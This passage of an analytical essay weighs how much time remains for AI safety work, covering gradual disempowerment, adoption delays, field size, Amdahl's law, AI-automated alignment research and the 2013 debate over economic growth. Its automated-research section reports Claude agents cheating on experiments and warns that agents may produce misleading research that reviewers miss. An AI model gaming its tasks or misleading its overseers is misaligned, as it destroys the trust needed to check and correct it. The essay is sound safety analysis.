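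Someone who thinks that safety work can't change the outcome after the handover should put the deadline near the SAR date. If Kokotajlo is right, setting a later deadline by waiting for a visible takeover would mean spending the extra years on work that can't change anything.

### If people lose control gradually

Kokotajlo added the caveat that influence over the future might disappear over several years, and that the loss might have started already. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) builds a theory of catastrophe on this possibility. The catastrophe it describes requires no sudden jump in AI ability and no plot by AI systems to seize power.

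One argument starts from the reasons economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well at present. People steer these systems deliberately, by voting and by choosing what to buy. But the systems also need human labor, which gives people influence even when they aren't trying to use it. In the United States, consumers account for about 70 percent of spending in the economy, and for over a century about 60 percent of national income has gone to workers. If AI replaces workers, most of that money will stop going to them, and they will have less to spend. A government funded by taxes on AI profits also has less reason to care what its citizens want.

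Competition drives the process, because a company that insists on close human oversight loses business to one that lets AI decide. People have less reason to learn skills that they expect AI to take over, so human abilities may decline before AI can replace them. Companies that profit from replacing people can use the money to influence both policy and public opinion, so the usual remedies fail together. The economy might grow quickly throughout, which would make people's loss of influence hard to see.

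On this theory, there is no single event for a forecaster to date. The SAR milestone is the wrong one to watch because the danger depends on how much of society's work people have handed to AI. Kulveit and colleagues also think technical researchers can't meet the deadline alone, because making each AI system do what its designers intend would not be enough. They want ways to estimate how much influence people have lost and to protect what remains. But they still expect the loss to become effectively irreversible, so there would be a last chance to act, even if nobody recognized it at the time.

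Mowshowitz replies that it is still useful to talk about a point of no return, even if the ability to change course fades without one decisive moment. Suppose that this ability falls steadily from full strength to nothing over ten years. Treating the decline as a sudden loss after five years of full control gives the same total influence. But the approximation is poor for a research program that takes seven years. Its results would be worthless after a sudden loss in year five, while with a gradual loss the researchers would finish with 30 percent of their influence left.

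*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes the gradual scenarios for assuming that AI progress continues uninterrupted while people lose power. This assumption matters for the deadline because, if economic or political trouble interrupted progress, people might have time to recover some of their influence and might never reach a point of no return.

### If AI spreads slowly

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University go further and reject the deadline. They regard AI as a normal technology, meaning one about as important as the industrial revolution. *Lab vs. Life*, a discussion of their work, quotes their prediction that AI will transform the economy and society slowly, "on the timescale of decades".

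Narayanan's slides, *AI as Normal Technology*, use large language models to illustrate the stages that take up this time. First researchers invent the models, then companies turn them into products such as AI code editors. Individuals begin to make simple apps with these products, and people change what they expect software to do for them only later. In a newsletter with the same title, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) describe some of the limits on how quickly a new ability can have economic effects. Companies have to build products, reorganize how their staff work and deal with regulation.

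If they are right, an SAR would begin a long period of adjustment in which people could notice and correct mistakes. Kapoor and Narayanan would rather spend money on resilience, meaning defenses spread across society that don't depend on preventing everyone from getting a dangerous ability. Most of this work is worth doing whether advanced AI arrives in 2027 or 2047. In *A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?*, they describe warnings of existential risk from AI as sincere but wrong. They accept, however, that AI can gradually damage institutions, for example when chatbots answer questions about the news and fewer people visit the sites that report it.

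*My AI Opinions*, an Astral Codex Ten essay, estimates the delay between the first AI that could do 90 percent of knowledge-work jobs and AI actually doing half of them. It gives a 25 percent chance that this will take less than three years and a 50 percent chance that it will take less than ten. Gradual disempowerment can't go very far until AI does a large share of society's work, so a long delay would leave more time to prevent it.

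The delay gives much less protection against a takeover that begins inside an AI company. The company can use a new model for its own research as soon as the model works, without finding customers or waiting for other firms to reorganize. METR's evidence of faster progress at Anthropic concerns this kind of use. *Existential and/or Normal Technology* adds that profit and the rivalry between the United States and China will push governments and companies to remove obstacles. In the *AI 2027* scenario, both countries set up special economic zones with fewer rules.

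Kapoor and Narayanan apply the argument from slow adoption only to economic effects. They note that an attacker can do harm without the slow work of changing an organization. They think the outcome of such attacks depends on whether a new ability helps attackers more than defenders, and that society can prepare. They also think it is worth studying whether groups of AI agents could take over the internet. They therefore disagree with the defenders of the deadline about whether events that don't depend on slow adoption could be impossible to undo.

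### The time needed to put a finding into use

A safety finding has to be in use before the deadline, whatever event sets that deadline. Adoption time is the delay between a research result and its use in the systems that matter. Other researchers have to reproduce the result, and engineers have to test it on a large model and build it into training. If competitors are close behind, they have to adopt it too. If the deadline is 36 months away and adoption takes 6 months, researchers have 30 months to produce the result.

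In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues describe a promising result that failed at this stage. AI agents had found a way for a weak model to supervise the training of a stronger one, and it worked well on two small models. When the researchers tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, their best version raised the score by half a point, too little to distinguish from noise. They suspected that their way of getting judgments from the large model was too crude, and they had several others left to try. Adopting a result may therefore require more research, which makes the adoption time hard to estimate.

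Findings that need a government to act can take far longer. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of pandemic preparedness, where the danger was well known and the cost of preparing was low. At least 11 high-level panels and commissions have made specific recommendations since the 2009 flu pandemic, and governments never carried out most of them. A safety plan that depends on new laws might therefore take years to adopt, even if its technical part is ready.

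### Researcher-years

Most estimates of how much safety work can be done in the time left start with the number of people doing it. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) counted about 600 full-time equivalents in technical AI safety and 500 in governance, advocacy and other non-technical work. The same author's 2022 estimates were 300 for technical work and 100 for non-technical work. The technical field was growing by about 21 percent a year.

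At this rate, 600 researchers would supply about 1,900 researcher-years of work over the next 30 months and about 5,000 over the next 60. The second figure is more than double the first because the field would be larger in the later years. A delay therefore looks more valuable when the window is measured in researcher-years rather than calendar time.

The count is rough because its author guessed each organization's size intuitively after looking at team pages, LinkedIn profiles and published work. The totals for past years use each organization's present size for every year since it was founded, which makes the early field look too large and its growth too slow. One reader noticed that each revision had raised the historical figures and suggested that the current total might be 50 to 100 percent too low.

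Definitions make an even bigger difference. Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?* reports a count by the business intelligence firm Glass.ai, which found 373 safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. Glass.ai found 119 at Anthropic, where the field growth analysis had found 40. Its count included people who work on security and on protecting users' mental health, as well as fellows on temporary contracts. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all said the figures were too low but declined to supply their own. Anthropic said all its main teams work on safety.

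### Why more staff may not help

Researcher-years are a good measure only for parallel work. The computer architect Gene Amdahl explained the limit in 1967 for machines with many processors. Suppose that *n* workers can share a fraction *p* of a job equally, while the rest takes just as long however many there are. Amdahl's law gives the factor by which they finish faster than one worker would:

speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − *p*) + *p* ÷ *n*).

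As *n* grows, the last term shrinks towards zero, but the speed-up never exceeds 1 ÷ (1 − *p*).

An alignment problem might take one team 40 months. Other teams could share 12 months of experiments, so *p* is 0.3. The other 28 months are four steps of 7 months, each of which needs the result of the one before. Two teams would finish in 34 months and six teams in 30, just inside the window from the earlier example. Ten teams would need a little over 29 months, and a thousand would still need 28. If the window were 27 months, no number of teams could finish in time.

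The law treats the length of the serial part as fixed, but research managers can sometimes shorten it. If a step has three plausible outcomes, three teams can begin the next step at once, each assuming a different one. Two of them will waste their time, but the project will save months. If a step takes long because good ideas are rare, several teams searching separately will probably find one sooner than a single team would. Neither method works when a team needs a new concept that nobody can describe in advance, as may be the case in alignment theory. Nobody has measured how much of alignment research depends on such concepts, so the four steps are only an illustration.

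### Whether AI labor enlarges the window

AI companies hope to make up for the shortage of researchers by using AI. OpenAI's Superalignment team set out in 2023 to build "a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher", according to Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?*. The team has since collapsed, but the idea has spread. Cotra told 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, that the published safety plans of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all involve relying more heavily on AI as it improves.

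Some people conclude that most of the safety work that matters will happen shortly before the deadline, when AI can do much of it. *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research* reports the common remark that present work is marginal because the relevant work will be done at "crunch time". The essay suggests that people who say this are short of ideas, but also states that the remark has a certain logic if AI is going to dominate alignment research.

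There is now some evidence of how well AI can do such research. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes an experiment by Wen and colleagues in which a weak model supervised the training of a stronger one. The weak model stood in for humans, and the stronger one for an AI that humans can't easily supervise. A score of 0 percent meant the strong model did no better than the weak one, and 100 percent meant it performed at its best. Two researchers spent seven days tuning existing methods and reached 23 percent. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five more days and reached 97 percent, at a cost of about $18,000. Their best method also scored 94 percent on mathematics and 47 percent on coding, neither of which they had used while developing it. Their second-best method made the coding results worse.

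Wen and colleagues suggest that thousands of such agents could compress months of human research into hours. But they chose models so small that each training run took under two hours. When an experiment needs a large model, the agents have to wait for it, and more agents won't make it finish sooner. More agents also don't guarantee more ideas. When the researchers didn't give each of the nine copies a different starting point, the copies soon settled on similar approaches and made much less progress.

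In a later study, Anthropic had Claude try to reduce ten kinds of misbehavior, including deception and flattery. On small models, it closed 26 to 96 percent of the gap to a perfect score, depending on the problem. On deception it averaged 85 percent, while six experienced safety researchers averaged 20 percent. The conditions favored Claude, which could test and revise its ideas, sometimes more than 150 times, while the humans had up to eight hours and no chance to revise.

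In the same study's trial on a much larger system, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to correct an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet gone through most of its alignment training. Within 60 hours, Sonnet closed 65 percent of the gap, compared with 72 percent for the version Anthropic released. This is good evidence that AI can speed up work on failures people already know how to measure, but much weaker evidence about new concepts. On flattery, for instance, 98 percent of Claude's proposals used the same published technique. Anthropic also didn't test whether the improvements would survive extensive further training on other tasks.

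### Trusting and checking the work

The agents sometimes cheated. In the first experiment, one noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually correct, and told the strong model to choose that answer instead of learning from its teacher. Anthropic detected such entries and disqualified them. In the later study, it found attempts to cheat in 39 of about 1,600 transcripts. Anthropic was cautiously optimistic that it had caught most attempts, because Claude's reasoning still tends to reveal them, but warned that this might not be true of future models.

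An honest agent can also produce misleading research. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, considers tasks with no clear standard of success, on which human judgment is systematically unreliable. People train agents to produce work that reviewers approve of, so the remaining mistakes will tend to be the ones reviewers are least likely to catch. These mistakes may not resemble human ones, and some arguments may be too difficult for people to evaluate. Agents with the same training may also make the same errors, in which case their agreement is weak evidence that they are right. Developers could then release a dangerous system because they have collected a great deal of persuasive evidence that it is safe.

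Cotra describes the resulting dilemma. If people check everything the AI does, they slow the research down. If they don't, they may give the AI the power to take over. Amdahl's law applies to the first choice because faster AI doesn't shorten human checking. If checking takes two months of each seven-month step, even infinitely fast AI would still need eight months for the four steps, so the research could go at most 3.5 times faster. Better methods of checking would raise this limit. Wen and colleagues accordingly expect the main bottleneck in alignment research to move from proposing ideas to designing reliable tests of them.

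People who postpone safety work until AI can help will also have less time to check it. *“Endgame Safety” for AGI* acknowledges that researchers close to AGI will know more about how advanced AI works, but argues that they will be severely short of time, since someone else may deploy a system if they don't.

### The same AI also brings the deadline closer

AI that can do safety research can usually do capabilities research too, and may be better at it. *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* rates five areas of each from 1 to 10 on seven factors, such as task length and feedback quality, and averages these ratings with estimates from three AI models. Capabilities research scored 6.45 overall and safety research 5.21, where a higher score means that AI can speed up the area more easily. The two areas furthest apart were agent scaffolding (7.35), which is the software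 that lets a model act on its own, and alignment theory (4.04).

Feedback explains much of the difference. A researcher who makes training more efficient can measure the improvement, while progress in alignment theory is very hard to verify. Feedback scores averaged 7.5 in the capabilities areas and 3.4 in the safety areas. Safety research's one advantage is that a shortage of compute holds it back less. The author spent about a week on the forecast and warned that the result was sensitive to the weight given to each factor. The method also ignores how easily each kind of research divides into parallel work, so it supports a guess about which field will speed up first but not an estimate of how far ahead it will get.

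Companies could compensate by giving more of their AI labor to safety. Wiblin, summarizing the interview with Cotra, says none of them has committed to a particular share. If the four companies in Glass.ai's count divided AI labor the way they divide their staff, safety would get a little over 3 percent of it.

Even if AI sped up safety and capabilities research equally, safety researchers could lose ground if adoption did not speed up too. With the 36-month deadline and 6 months for adoption, researchers have 30 months. Their four steps take 28, so they finish with 2 months to spare. If AI speeds up both fields by a factor of 1.7, as it may already be doing for capabilities research at Anthropic, the four steps take 28 ÷ 1.7, or about 16.5 months. The deadline moves to 36 ÷ 1.7, or about 21.2 months, but adoption still takes 6 months. That leaves about 15.2 months for research, so the researchers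 finish about 1.3 months late.

| What speeds up | Research takes | Time left for research | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 28 months | 30 months | 2 months to spare |
| Both kinds of research, 1.7 times | 16.5 months | 15.2 months | 1.3 months late |
| Both kinds of research and adoption, 1.7 times | 16.5 months | 17.6 months | 1.2 months to spare |
| Capabilities research 1.7 times, safety research 1.3 times | 21.5 months | 15.2 months | 6.4 months late |

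More generally, if a factor *s* speeds up both kinds of research and leaves adoption unchanged, the project fits only when

research time + *s* × adoption time ≤ deadline,

with all three times measured at the original pace. In this example, *s* can't exceed (36 − 28) ÷ 6, or about 1.33. The calculation assumes that research speed alone determines the deadline. If a company also had to wait for a data center, the deadline would move less and researchers would have more time.

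At a speed-up of 1.7, the researchers could still finish if they cut adoption time from 6 months to 4.7. Claude's 60-hour trial on a large model suggests that AI could shorten the engineering part of adoption, but the trial did not shorten the time needed to persuade a competitor or pass a law. If adoption still took 6 months, AI would have to speed up safety research by a factor of at least 1.85 while speeding up capabilities research by only 1.7.

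## Why slower economic growth was thought to help safety research

As the world gets richer, more people tend to work on AI and they can afford more computing power, which partly determines when dangerous AI arrives. Safety research also gets more people and money, so it isn't obvious which side gains more. In his June 2013 post, Yudkowsky said he thought a world growing at 1 percent a year would have a better chance of building friendly AI first than one growing at 4 percent. He didn't like this conclusion. He had grown up believing that growth might account for most of the difference between modern life and the Middle Ages, and he still thought it was good in any future that didn't depend on AI.

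### The argument

If a race between friendly and unfriendly AI decides everything, the other benefits of growth matter only as far as they affect who wins. Yudkowsky thought unfriendly AI would probably win because building friendly AI required a theory of stable self-improvement, meaning a way for an AI to rewrite itself repeatedly without its goals drifting. Researchers might also fail to give it the right goals in the first place. He expected the work to be mathematical and to depend on insights that build on earlier ones, which gives it great serial depth.

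Work on dangerous AI seemed easier to divide up, because people could cobble it together from many parts without understanding why the whole thing worked. A commenter explained that friendly AI can't be built this way, because its makers have to understand the entire system to know that it will keep its original goals. This favors clean, simple code. A tangle of programs running on enormous computing power might be just as capable, but nobody could predict what it would do before switching it on. Cheap computing power is therefore more useful to people who don't need to understand what they build.

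Economic growth gives more researchers and computers to both the builders of dangerous AI and the people working on safety. The builders can use them in parallel and finish earlier. Safety researchers have to finish each step before starting the next, so for them growth mainly brings the deadline closer.

Yudkowsky expected people to reply by naming some good effect of growth, and he warned that counting only the benefits to safety can always make growth look good. A richer world gives more to charity, including to AI safety, but it also spends more on AI. It may find ways to raise human intelligence sooner, but the same scientific progress brings dangerous AI closer. It produces more geniuses, but some of them will help build dangerous AI.

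He wanted to know whether a conscientious person should take or avoid chances to help the world economy grow. One such chance was his own idea for a network of robotic electric cars, which he thought a country could build with existing technology. He did not propose slowing the economy, and in a note added to the post he wrote that trying to do so would probably have very small effects and that many ways of trying were risky. In the comments he made an exception for people who start companies and give away much of what they earn. An ordinary startup adds almost nothing to world growth, but its founder's donations could be a large share of the money for safety research.

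Later in the discussion, Yudkowsky imagined that the growth from 1913 to 2013 had taken ten years less, so that the world reached its 2013 level of development in 2003. He asked whether people would then be better or worse placed to build friendly AI. Asking instead whether a poorer world would be wiser is misleading, because poverty changes so many other things. The change in growth here is small, since a century of growth at 3 percent a year fits into 90 years at about 3.3 percent. People in the faster world would have the same wealth and computers, but would have had ten fewer years to think.

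### A small model

A simple model shows what the argument needs. Suppose that the effort going into AI capabilities grows at the same rate as the economy, *g*, and measure it in units of one year's effort at today's level. Dangerous AI arrives once the total reaches 40 units. The number 40 is arbitrary, but it gives dates similar to those people had in mind in 2013. The deadline is then the number of years *T* for which

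(e^(*gT*) − 1) ÷ *g* = 40.

In a numerical version of Yudkowsky's argument, the deadline is 40 years away with no economic growth, 33.6 years away at 1 percent growth, and 23.9 years away at 4 percent. If safety research needs 30 years of consecutive steps, it will finish in time at 1 percent growth but not at 4 percent. The threshold is about 1.8 percent.

The calculation so far ignores how much safety work people do in those years. That depends on growth elasticity, the percentage by which effort in a field rises when the economy grows by one percent. If safety effort has an elasticity of 1, it grows exactly as fast as the economy. At 2, it grows twice as fast. At 0, it stays at today's level. Writing the elasticity as *ε*, the total safety effort before the deadline is

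((1 + 40*g*)^*ε* − 1) ÷ (*εg*),

again in units of one year's effort at today's level.

| Elasticity of safety effort | Total by the deadline at 1% growth | Total by the deadline at 4% growth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33.6 units | 23.9 units |
| 0.5 | 36.6 units | 30.6 units |
| 1 | 40 units | 40 units |
| 2 | 48 units | 72 units |

When the elasticity is 1, both kinds of effort grow at the same rate. Safety work reaches 40 units when capability work does, and economic growth only changes how soon this happens. The fast-growing world does more safety work before its deadline than the slow-growing one if the elasticity is above 1, and less if it is below 1.

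Real projects need both time and effort, so whether slow or fast growth is better depends on the project. With an elasticity of 2, a project that needs 45 units of effort and 30 consecutive years will succeed only in the slow world, because the fast one runs out of time. If it instead needs 60 units and 20 years, it will succeed only in the fast world, because too little work gets done in the slow one. A project that needs 60 units and 30 years will fail at every growth rate, since enough effort requires growth above 2.5 percent, while enough time requires growth below about 1.8 percent.

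The model also assumes that capability effort has an elasticity of 1. At any other value, growth would be neutral if safety effort had the same elasticity. Whether slower growth helps therefore depends on how strongly each field responds to growth, and on whether safety research contains a chain of steps too long to finish in the time available. Yudkowsky's critics disputed both points, and some questioned whether a slower economy would slow AI research.

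### Whether growth gives researchers more time to think

Katja Grace, who later co-founded AI Impacts, accepted Yudkowsky's other assumptions but argued that he had the effect on serial work backwards. In her view, unless the population grows too, a richer economy lets each person get more done in a lifetime but does not put many more people on a problem. One researcher can then do in sequence what several would otherwise have divided between them, and fewer newcomers have to start from ignorance. She compared growth to slowing down time, because it lets people do things faster, and gave the example of robotic cars, which free researchers from driving.

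This changes the meaning of the 30 years in the model. Suppose the speed at which researchers work through serial steps grows as fast as the economy. Both worlds then complete 40 years' worth of steps, measured at today's pace, and both meet the deadline. If only half of economic growth turns into faster thinking, the slow world completes 36.6 years' worth and the fast one 30.6. Slower growth is still better in that case, but safety research finishes in both worlds.

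The argument is weakest where it assumes that a more productive economy makes people think faster. An economy can grow because its factories improve, without its mathematicians understanding proofs any sooner. Grace anticipated this objection, writing that growth might speed up everything except people's ability to think and prepare, but that this wasn't obviously true and would be a different argument.

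Paul Christiano, the AI safety researcher who was Yudkowsky's main opponent in the comments, agreed with Grace, which Yudkowsky had not expected. Christiano pointed out that growth leaves about the same number of people working on AI at any one moment, so it makes little difference if research suffers from too many people working at once. Growth helps if research suffers from too many different people working on it over the years, because each person then does a larger part of the project. He thought growth might also draw people into AI from other jobs, but only a few. Yudkowsky began to wonder whether they were talking about different things.

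I think part of the confusion comes from the word "parallel".

Yudkowsky compared how many years each world has before its deadline, while Grace compared how much one person gets done in a year. Both can be right, and the model should include both quantities.

Other commenters doubted that safety research was as serial as Yudkowsky believed. One suspected that people tend to overrate the serial depth of their own work because they know it so well. This commenter suggested they ask themselves whether they would rather have two copies of themselves for six months or one for a year. People who prefer the year think their work is serial, and they can check for bias by asking what they would choose for somebody in another field. The mathematician Owen Cotton-Barratt observed that institutions such as peer review already let many people share work that looks naturally serial, and that this has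 allowed mathematicians to explore new areas quickly.

Wei Dai thought that researchers would be held up more by giving an AI the right goals than by keeping those goals stable, because the first problem is more philosophical and the world has far less untapped talent for philosophy than for technical work. A friendly AI might also not need a theory for keeping its goals stable through a billion changes to its own code. If people found a general enough way to transfer goals, the AI could design an entirely new successor, pass its goals on, and repeat this only a few times. If the main obstacle is a shortage of philosophers, extra years help only if somebody uses them to find or train more.

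### Whether richer societies pay for more safety

Cotton-Barratt thought the most important unknown was how the elasticity of safety work compares with that of AI work. He leaned towards thinking that safety work has the higher elasticity, which in the model favors fast growth. AI research can make money soon, so it attracts funding even when times are hard. Safety research is a luxury in the short term, and a more prosperous society can devote a larger share of its people and money to it. He said the question needed more investigation. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) models a related effect, in which greater wealth makes a planner willing to pay more for safety.

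Wei Dai reached the opposite conclusion with his own numbers in the comments on Yudkowsky's post. In his example, dangerous AI takes 1,000 units of work and friendly AI takes 2,000. The world currently does 10 units a year on dangerous AI and 1 on friendly AI. Without growth, dangerous AI is 100 years away. If both kinds of work grow by 5 percent a year, it is about 35 years away. In both cases, safety research has completed only 100 of its 2,000 units when dangerous AI arrives.

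Dai preferred the slow world because it leaves more time for something to change the odds. If each year brings a 2 percent chance of a change large enough to save the situation, the chance that it happens at least once is 87 percent over the slow world's 100 years and 51 percent over the fast world's 35. To reach 87 percent in 35 years, growth would have to raise the yearly chance to about 5.6 percent. Dai accepted that growth might raise the yearly chance somewhat, but doubted it would raise it enough.

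Yudkowsky added that such a change would most likely come from the effective altruism and rationalist communities, which supplied most of the interest in AI safety and were growing faster than the economy. Cotton-Barratt called this perhaps the strongest argument that growth was bad at the time. A movement that grows independently of the economy loses more from an early deadline than a field that grows with it, because the movement is by far at its largest in the last few years before the deadline.

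In the model, if safety effort grows by 10 percent a year whatever the economy does, it adds up to 279 units by the deadline in the slow world and only 99 in the fast one. But the fast world would reach the same total if its safety effort grew by 16 percent a year. The movement would then be growing only 1.6 times as fast as in the slow world, although the economy grows four times as fast. Cotton-Barratt expected the movement to grow faster in a faster-growing economy, though by a smaller proportion than the economy itself. That would put the multiple between 1 and 4, which could be above or below 1.6, so we can't tell even from this argument which world is better.

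### What growth does not speed up

Christiano argued that if growth sped up everything equally, the same events would happen in the same order, only sooner, and nobody would end up better or worse off. The effect of growth therefore depends on what it speeds up less than the rest. A richer economy helps people advance the things they want, such as education, science, better government and more effective charity. Ageing, disease and natural disasters do not speed up, while wars, accidents and resource depletion speed up somewhat, but less than the economy does. A fast-growing world would therefore go through fewer wars and lose fewer experienced people before reaching any given technology. Christiano concluded that growth should help as long as people are mostly trying to do good things.

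War is an example of a state risk, a danger that accumulates for as long as a condition lasts. Suppose each year has a 0.5 percent chance of a war that ends all hope of friendly AI. The chance of such a war before the deadline is then 15.5 percent in the slow world and 11.3 percent in the fast one. To make up for the added risk, slower growth would have to raise the chance of success without a war by about 5 percent in relative terms, for example from 40 to 42 percent. That is easy if the extra years let researchers finish an indispensable chain of steps, but hard if they only make research slightly less crowded.

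Yudkowsky was not persuaded. He asked which of the good things on Christiano's list would save the world faster than computer science destroyed it, and he wanted to know how more factories and better schools would affect that race. He also didn't think it was obvious that moderately slower growth leads to world war.

Christiano didn't think people could reason reliably about the future through specific stories, but he reluctantly offered examples. He imagined someone deciding whether to run a powerful AI and correctly choosing to wait. He also imagined researchers arguing over which of two approaches is safer, where better education makes the good arguments more likely to win. Under threat of war or social collapse, the same people might run the less safe system because they have something more urgent to worry about.

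Yudkowsky replied that somebody would face the decision at roughly the same stage of scientific development in either world. He asked why people would decide more wisely in the fast world, where they would have had fewer years of serial thought beforehand. Christiano answered, much as Grace did, that if everything became 1 percent more efficient, people would get 1 percent more education over their lives, because they wouldn't age any faster.

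The disagreement about growth partly reflected an older one about how AI would arrive. Yudkowsky expected a single AI project to improve itself so quickly that it left the rest of the world behind, an event he called a local "foom". In that case, the outcome depends mostly on whether that project has the right theory. Christiano gave a very fast local foom only a small probability. If many people and institutions shape the arrival of AI over a longer period, peace and competent government have more chances to affect it, and the general benefits of growth matter more. Yudkowsky asked whether this explained their whole disagreement about growth. Christiano said it did not, because he expected better education and public debate to help even in a foom.

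### How likely the argument is to be right

Christiano also objected that the argument required too many things to be true at once. He broke it into five claims and wrote that he didn't see how anyone could give any of them more than an even chance. He put the probability of all five at less than 1 percent, and Yudkowsky replied with his own estimates.

| Claim | Yudkowsky's response |
|---|---|
| Whether AI is friendly or unfriendly matters most for the future | 5 to 1 or 10 to 1 in favor |
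| AI will come quite soon, and relevant work has begun | Not relevant |
| A theory of stable goals decides the outcome, and its main difficulty is serial depth | 2 to 1 to 4 to 1 in favor |
| Growth today noticeably affects how parallel AI research is | 10 to 1 or better in favor |

Christiano had listed the third row as two claims, but Yudkowsky treated them as one. He also thought the last claim hardly needed its own probability once someone had accepted the first. Multiplying Yudkowsky's odds gives the whole argument a probability of roughly 50 to 66 percent.

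He accused Christiano of what he called the unpacking fallacy, which is making an event look improbable by splitting one route to it into many steps, giving each a modest probability and ignoring the other routes. Somebody could have done this to the moon landing beforehand, and some of the listed steps would have turned out to be unnecessary. Christiano replied that most events that did happen were unlikely beforehand, just as a winning lottery number really is improbable before the draw.

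Yudkowsky is right that each claim in such a chain needs a probability that assumes the earlier ones are true, and that an even chance for each of five related claims is pessimistic. But Christiano also objected that the effect would be small even if all the claims were true. He guessed that a year in which the economy was 1 percent more productive would then make the future only 0.002 percent worse. He reduced this to 0.00002 percent to account for the low probability he gave the argument. Using Yudkowsky's odds instead raises the figure to only about 0.001 percent.

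The model gives a similar impression. At 4 percent growth, if capability effort is 1 percent higher for a single year and then returns to its old path, the deadline comes about a day and a half earlier. If the effort stays 1 percent higher forever, the deadline comes eight weeks earlier. Someone wondering whether to publish an idea for robotic cars could reasonably leave AI out of the decision.

Yudkowsky replied that he was asking only whether growth helps or harms, however small the effect. He recognized that this made the answer sensitive to every other effect of growth. He thought the main weakness in his argument was that growth seems to have many good consequences, which together might outweigh the loss of serial time. By the end of the discussion, both he and Dai were less sure that slower growth was good news, though neither had given up the idea.

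### Why the cause of a slowdown matters

Whatever slows an economy may affect AI more than the slowdown itself does. A commenter called Kawoomba gave the example of a cold war between the United States and China, which would reduce economic growth while directing a lot of money into technologies with military uses. Research is such a small part of the world economy that almost any such effect could outweigh the general rate of growth. Yudkowsky agreed.

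If a cold war in the model cuts growth from 4 percent to 1 percent but immediately raises capability effort by half, the deadline is 23.6 years away, slightly sooner than in the peaceful world growing at 4 percent. Safety researchers lose the ten years they would have gained from slower growth and also have to work in a more hostile world. Another commenter thought companies would be more willing than a nation at war to settle for limited AI tools. He preferred high growth and total peace to low growth and war.

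An economic slowdown might also not slow computing. Many rich countries had grown slowly for decades, which some economists call the Great Stagnation, and Yudkowsky had suggested that this might be good for AI safety. A commenter replied that, according to the investor Peter Thiel, the computer industry was the exception to the stagnation. If so, slow growth in the rest of the economy had done little to delay dangerous AI.

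Yudkowsky was much more confident that slower hardware progress would help. When someone asked him to imagine that computer chips improved by only 4 or 5 percent a year, in line with the economy, he thought that world would have a much better chance of survival. Its first AI would run on weaker machines and depend on better algorithms, and its people might find ways to raise human intelligence before they built AI. He had been relieved when the speed of individual processors stopped doubling every couple of years.

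One commenter objected that economic growth would do little to speed up chip development, because semiconductor research already had about as much money as it could use. Safety research had very little money and could use more, so growth would be good for safety. Yudkowsky answered that dangerous AI depends mostly on the total volume of research, which growth increases even when chips improve at a fixed rate. He suggested checking how the state of the economy affects science funding.

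The effect of a slowdown on people's attitudes is even harder to predict. One commenter expected that in hard times voters would take more technological risks in the hope of restoring growth, and would have less patience with people who warn about AI. Yudkowsky replied that someone could just as easily argue that a slow-growing society takes technological pessimism seriously while a booming one rushes into everything. Years later, another reader added that a society with very little growth might become bitter and cutthroat, and that safe development probably needs trust. These effects are all plausible, but nobody in the discussion had evidence of their size.

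### The argument and present-day safety research

Yudkowsky described safety research as mathematical work that depends on insight. In much of the alignment research done in 2025 and 2026, researchers instead train models, look for bad behavior, change the training and measure the result. In the Anthropic experiment in which nine copies of Claude outperformed two human researchers, the copies worked at the same time and ran many trials on small models. Work like this parallelizes well and gains from computing power just as capability research does, so the two differences between safety and capability research that were supposed to make growth harmful are much smaller here.

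Capability research is also harder to do in parallel than the 2013 argument implied, because adding staff doesn't make a large training run finish sooner. If capability research also involves long series of steps that must be done in order, extra wealth brings the deadline forward by less than the simple formula implies.

None of this refutes Yudkowsky, because his argument needs only one indispensable chain. The evidence that AI agents can quickly improve known methods on measurable failures doesn't show whether such a chain exists. There is little reason to expect one if testing and correcting each generation of models will be enough, and more reason if superhuman AI needs a new theory of what its goals are and how they stay fixed. Even then, Grace's point would still apply to how fast researchers get through the chain.

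Experimental safety research also can't begin until there are systems to experiment on. Nobody in 2013 could study how a large language model deceives its users, because none existed. Suppose that only the work done during the last 10 of the model's 40 units of capability effort is useful. That stage lasts 7.4 years at 1 percent growth and 4.2 years at 4 percent, so slower growth adds about three useful years, compared with almost ten if all the work counts. A slowdown that comes decades before this stage does little to help such research.

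The growth of the safety field gives mixed evidence about how much it depends on economic growth. The number of people in technical safety work roughly doubled between 2022 and 2025, much faster than any large economy grew, so something other than general prosperity must have attracted them. Yudkowsky could cite this to support his view that the field grows at its own pace. But AI was also improving quickly, and many people may have joined because of that progress. If so, a slower AI industry would also have recruited fewer safety researchers, which would reduce the benefit of delay. Safety staff at AI companies depend even more directly on the industry, since its investors and customers pay their salaries.

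How much slower growth delays dangerous AI depends heavily on how soon AI is coming, though Yudkowsky said in his reply to Christiano's list that he didn't see why that mattered. With 40 units of capability effort left, growth of 1 percent instead of 4 percent delays dangerous AI by almost ten years. The delay is only about three weeks with 2 units left, which is closer to the forecasts of late 2026. General economic growth can make a larger difference over so short a period only if spending on AI responds to it much more than one for one.

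## What economic models say about growth and catastrophe

Yudkowsky and his critics discussed growth as part of a race to build AI. Economists have since asked, more broadly, whether faster growth raises or lowers civilization's chance of survival if technology keeps giving people new ways to destroy it. The best-known answer is that faster growth usually makes survival more likely, which is close to the opposite of Yudkowsky's conclusion.

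### State risk and transition risk

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom distinguished state risk, which builds up over time like the danger of war, from step risk, which people face once, when they move from one condition to another. Economists mostly call step risk "transition risk." Switching on the first AI that can outwit its makers is a transition risk if the danger depends on how they built it rather than how long they took.

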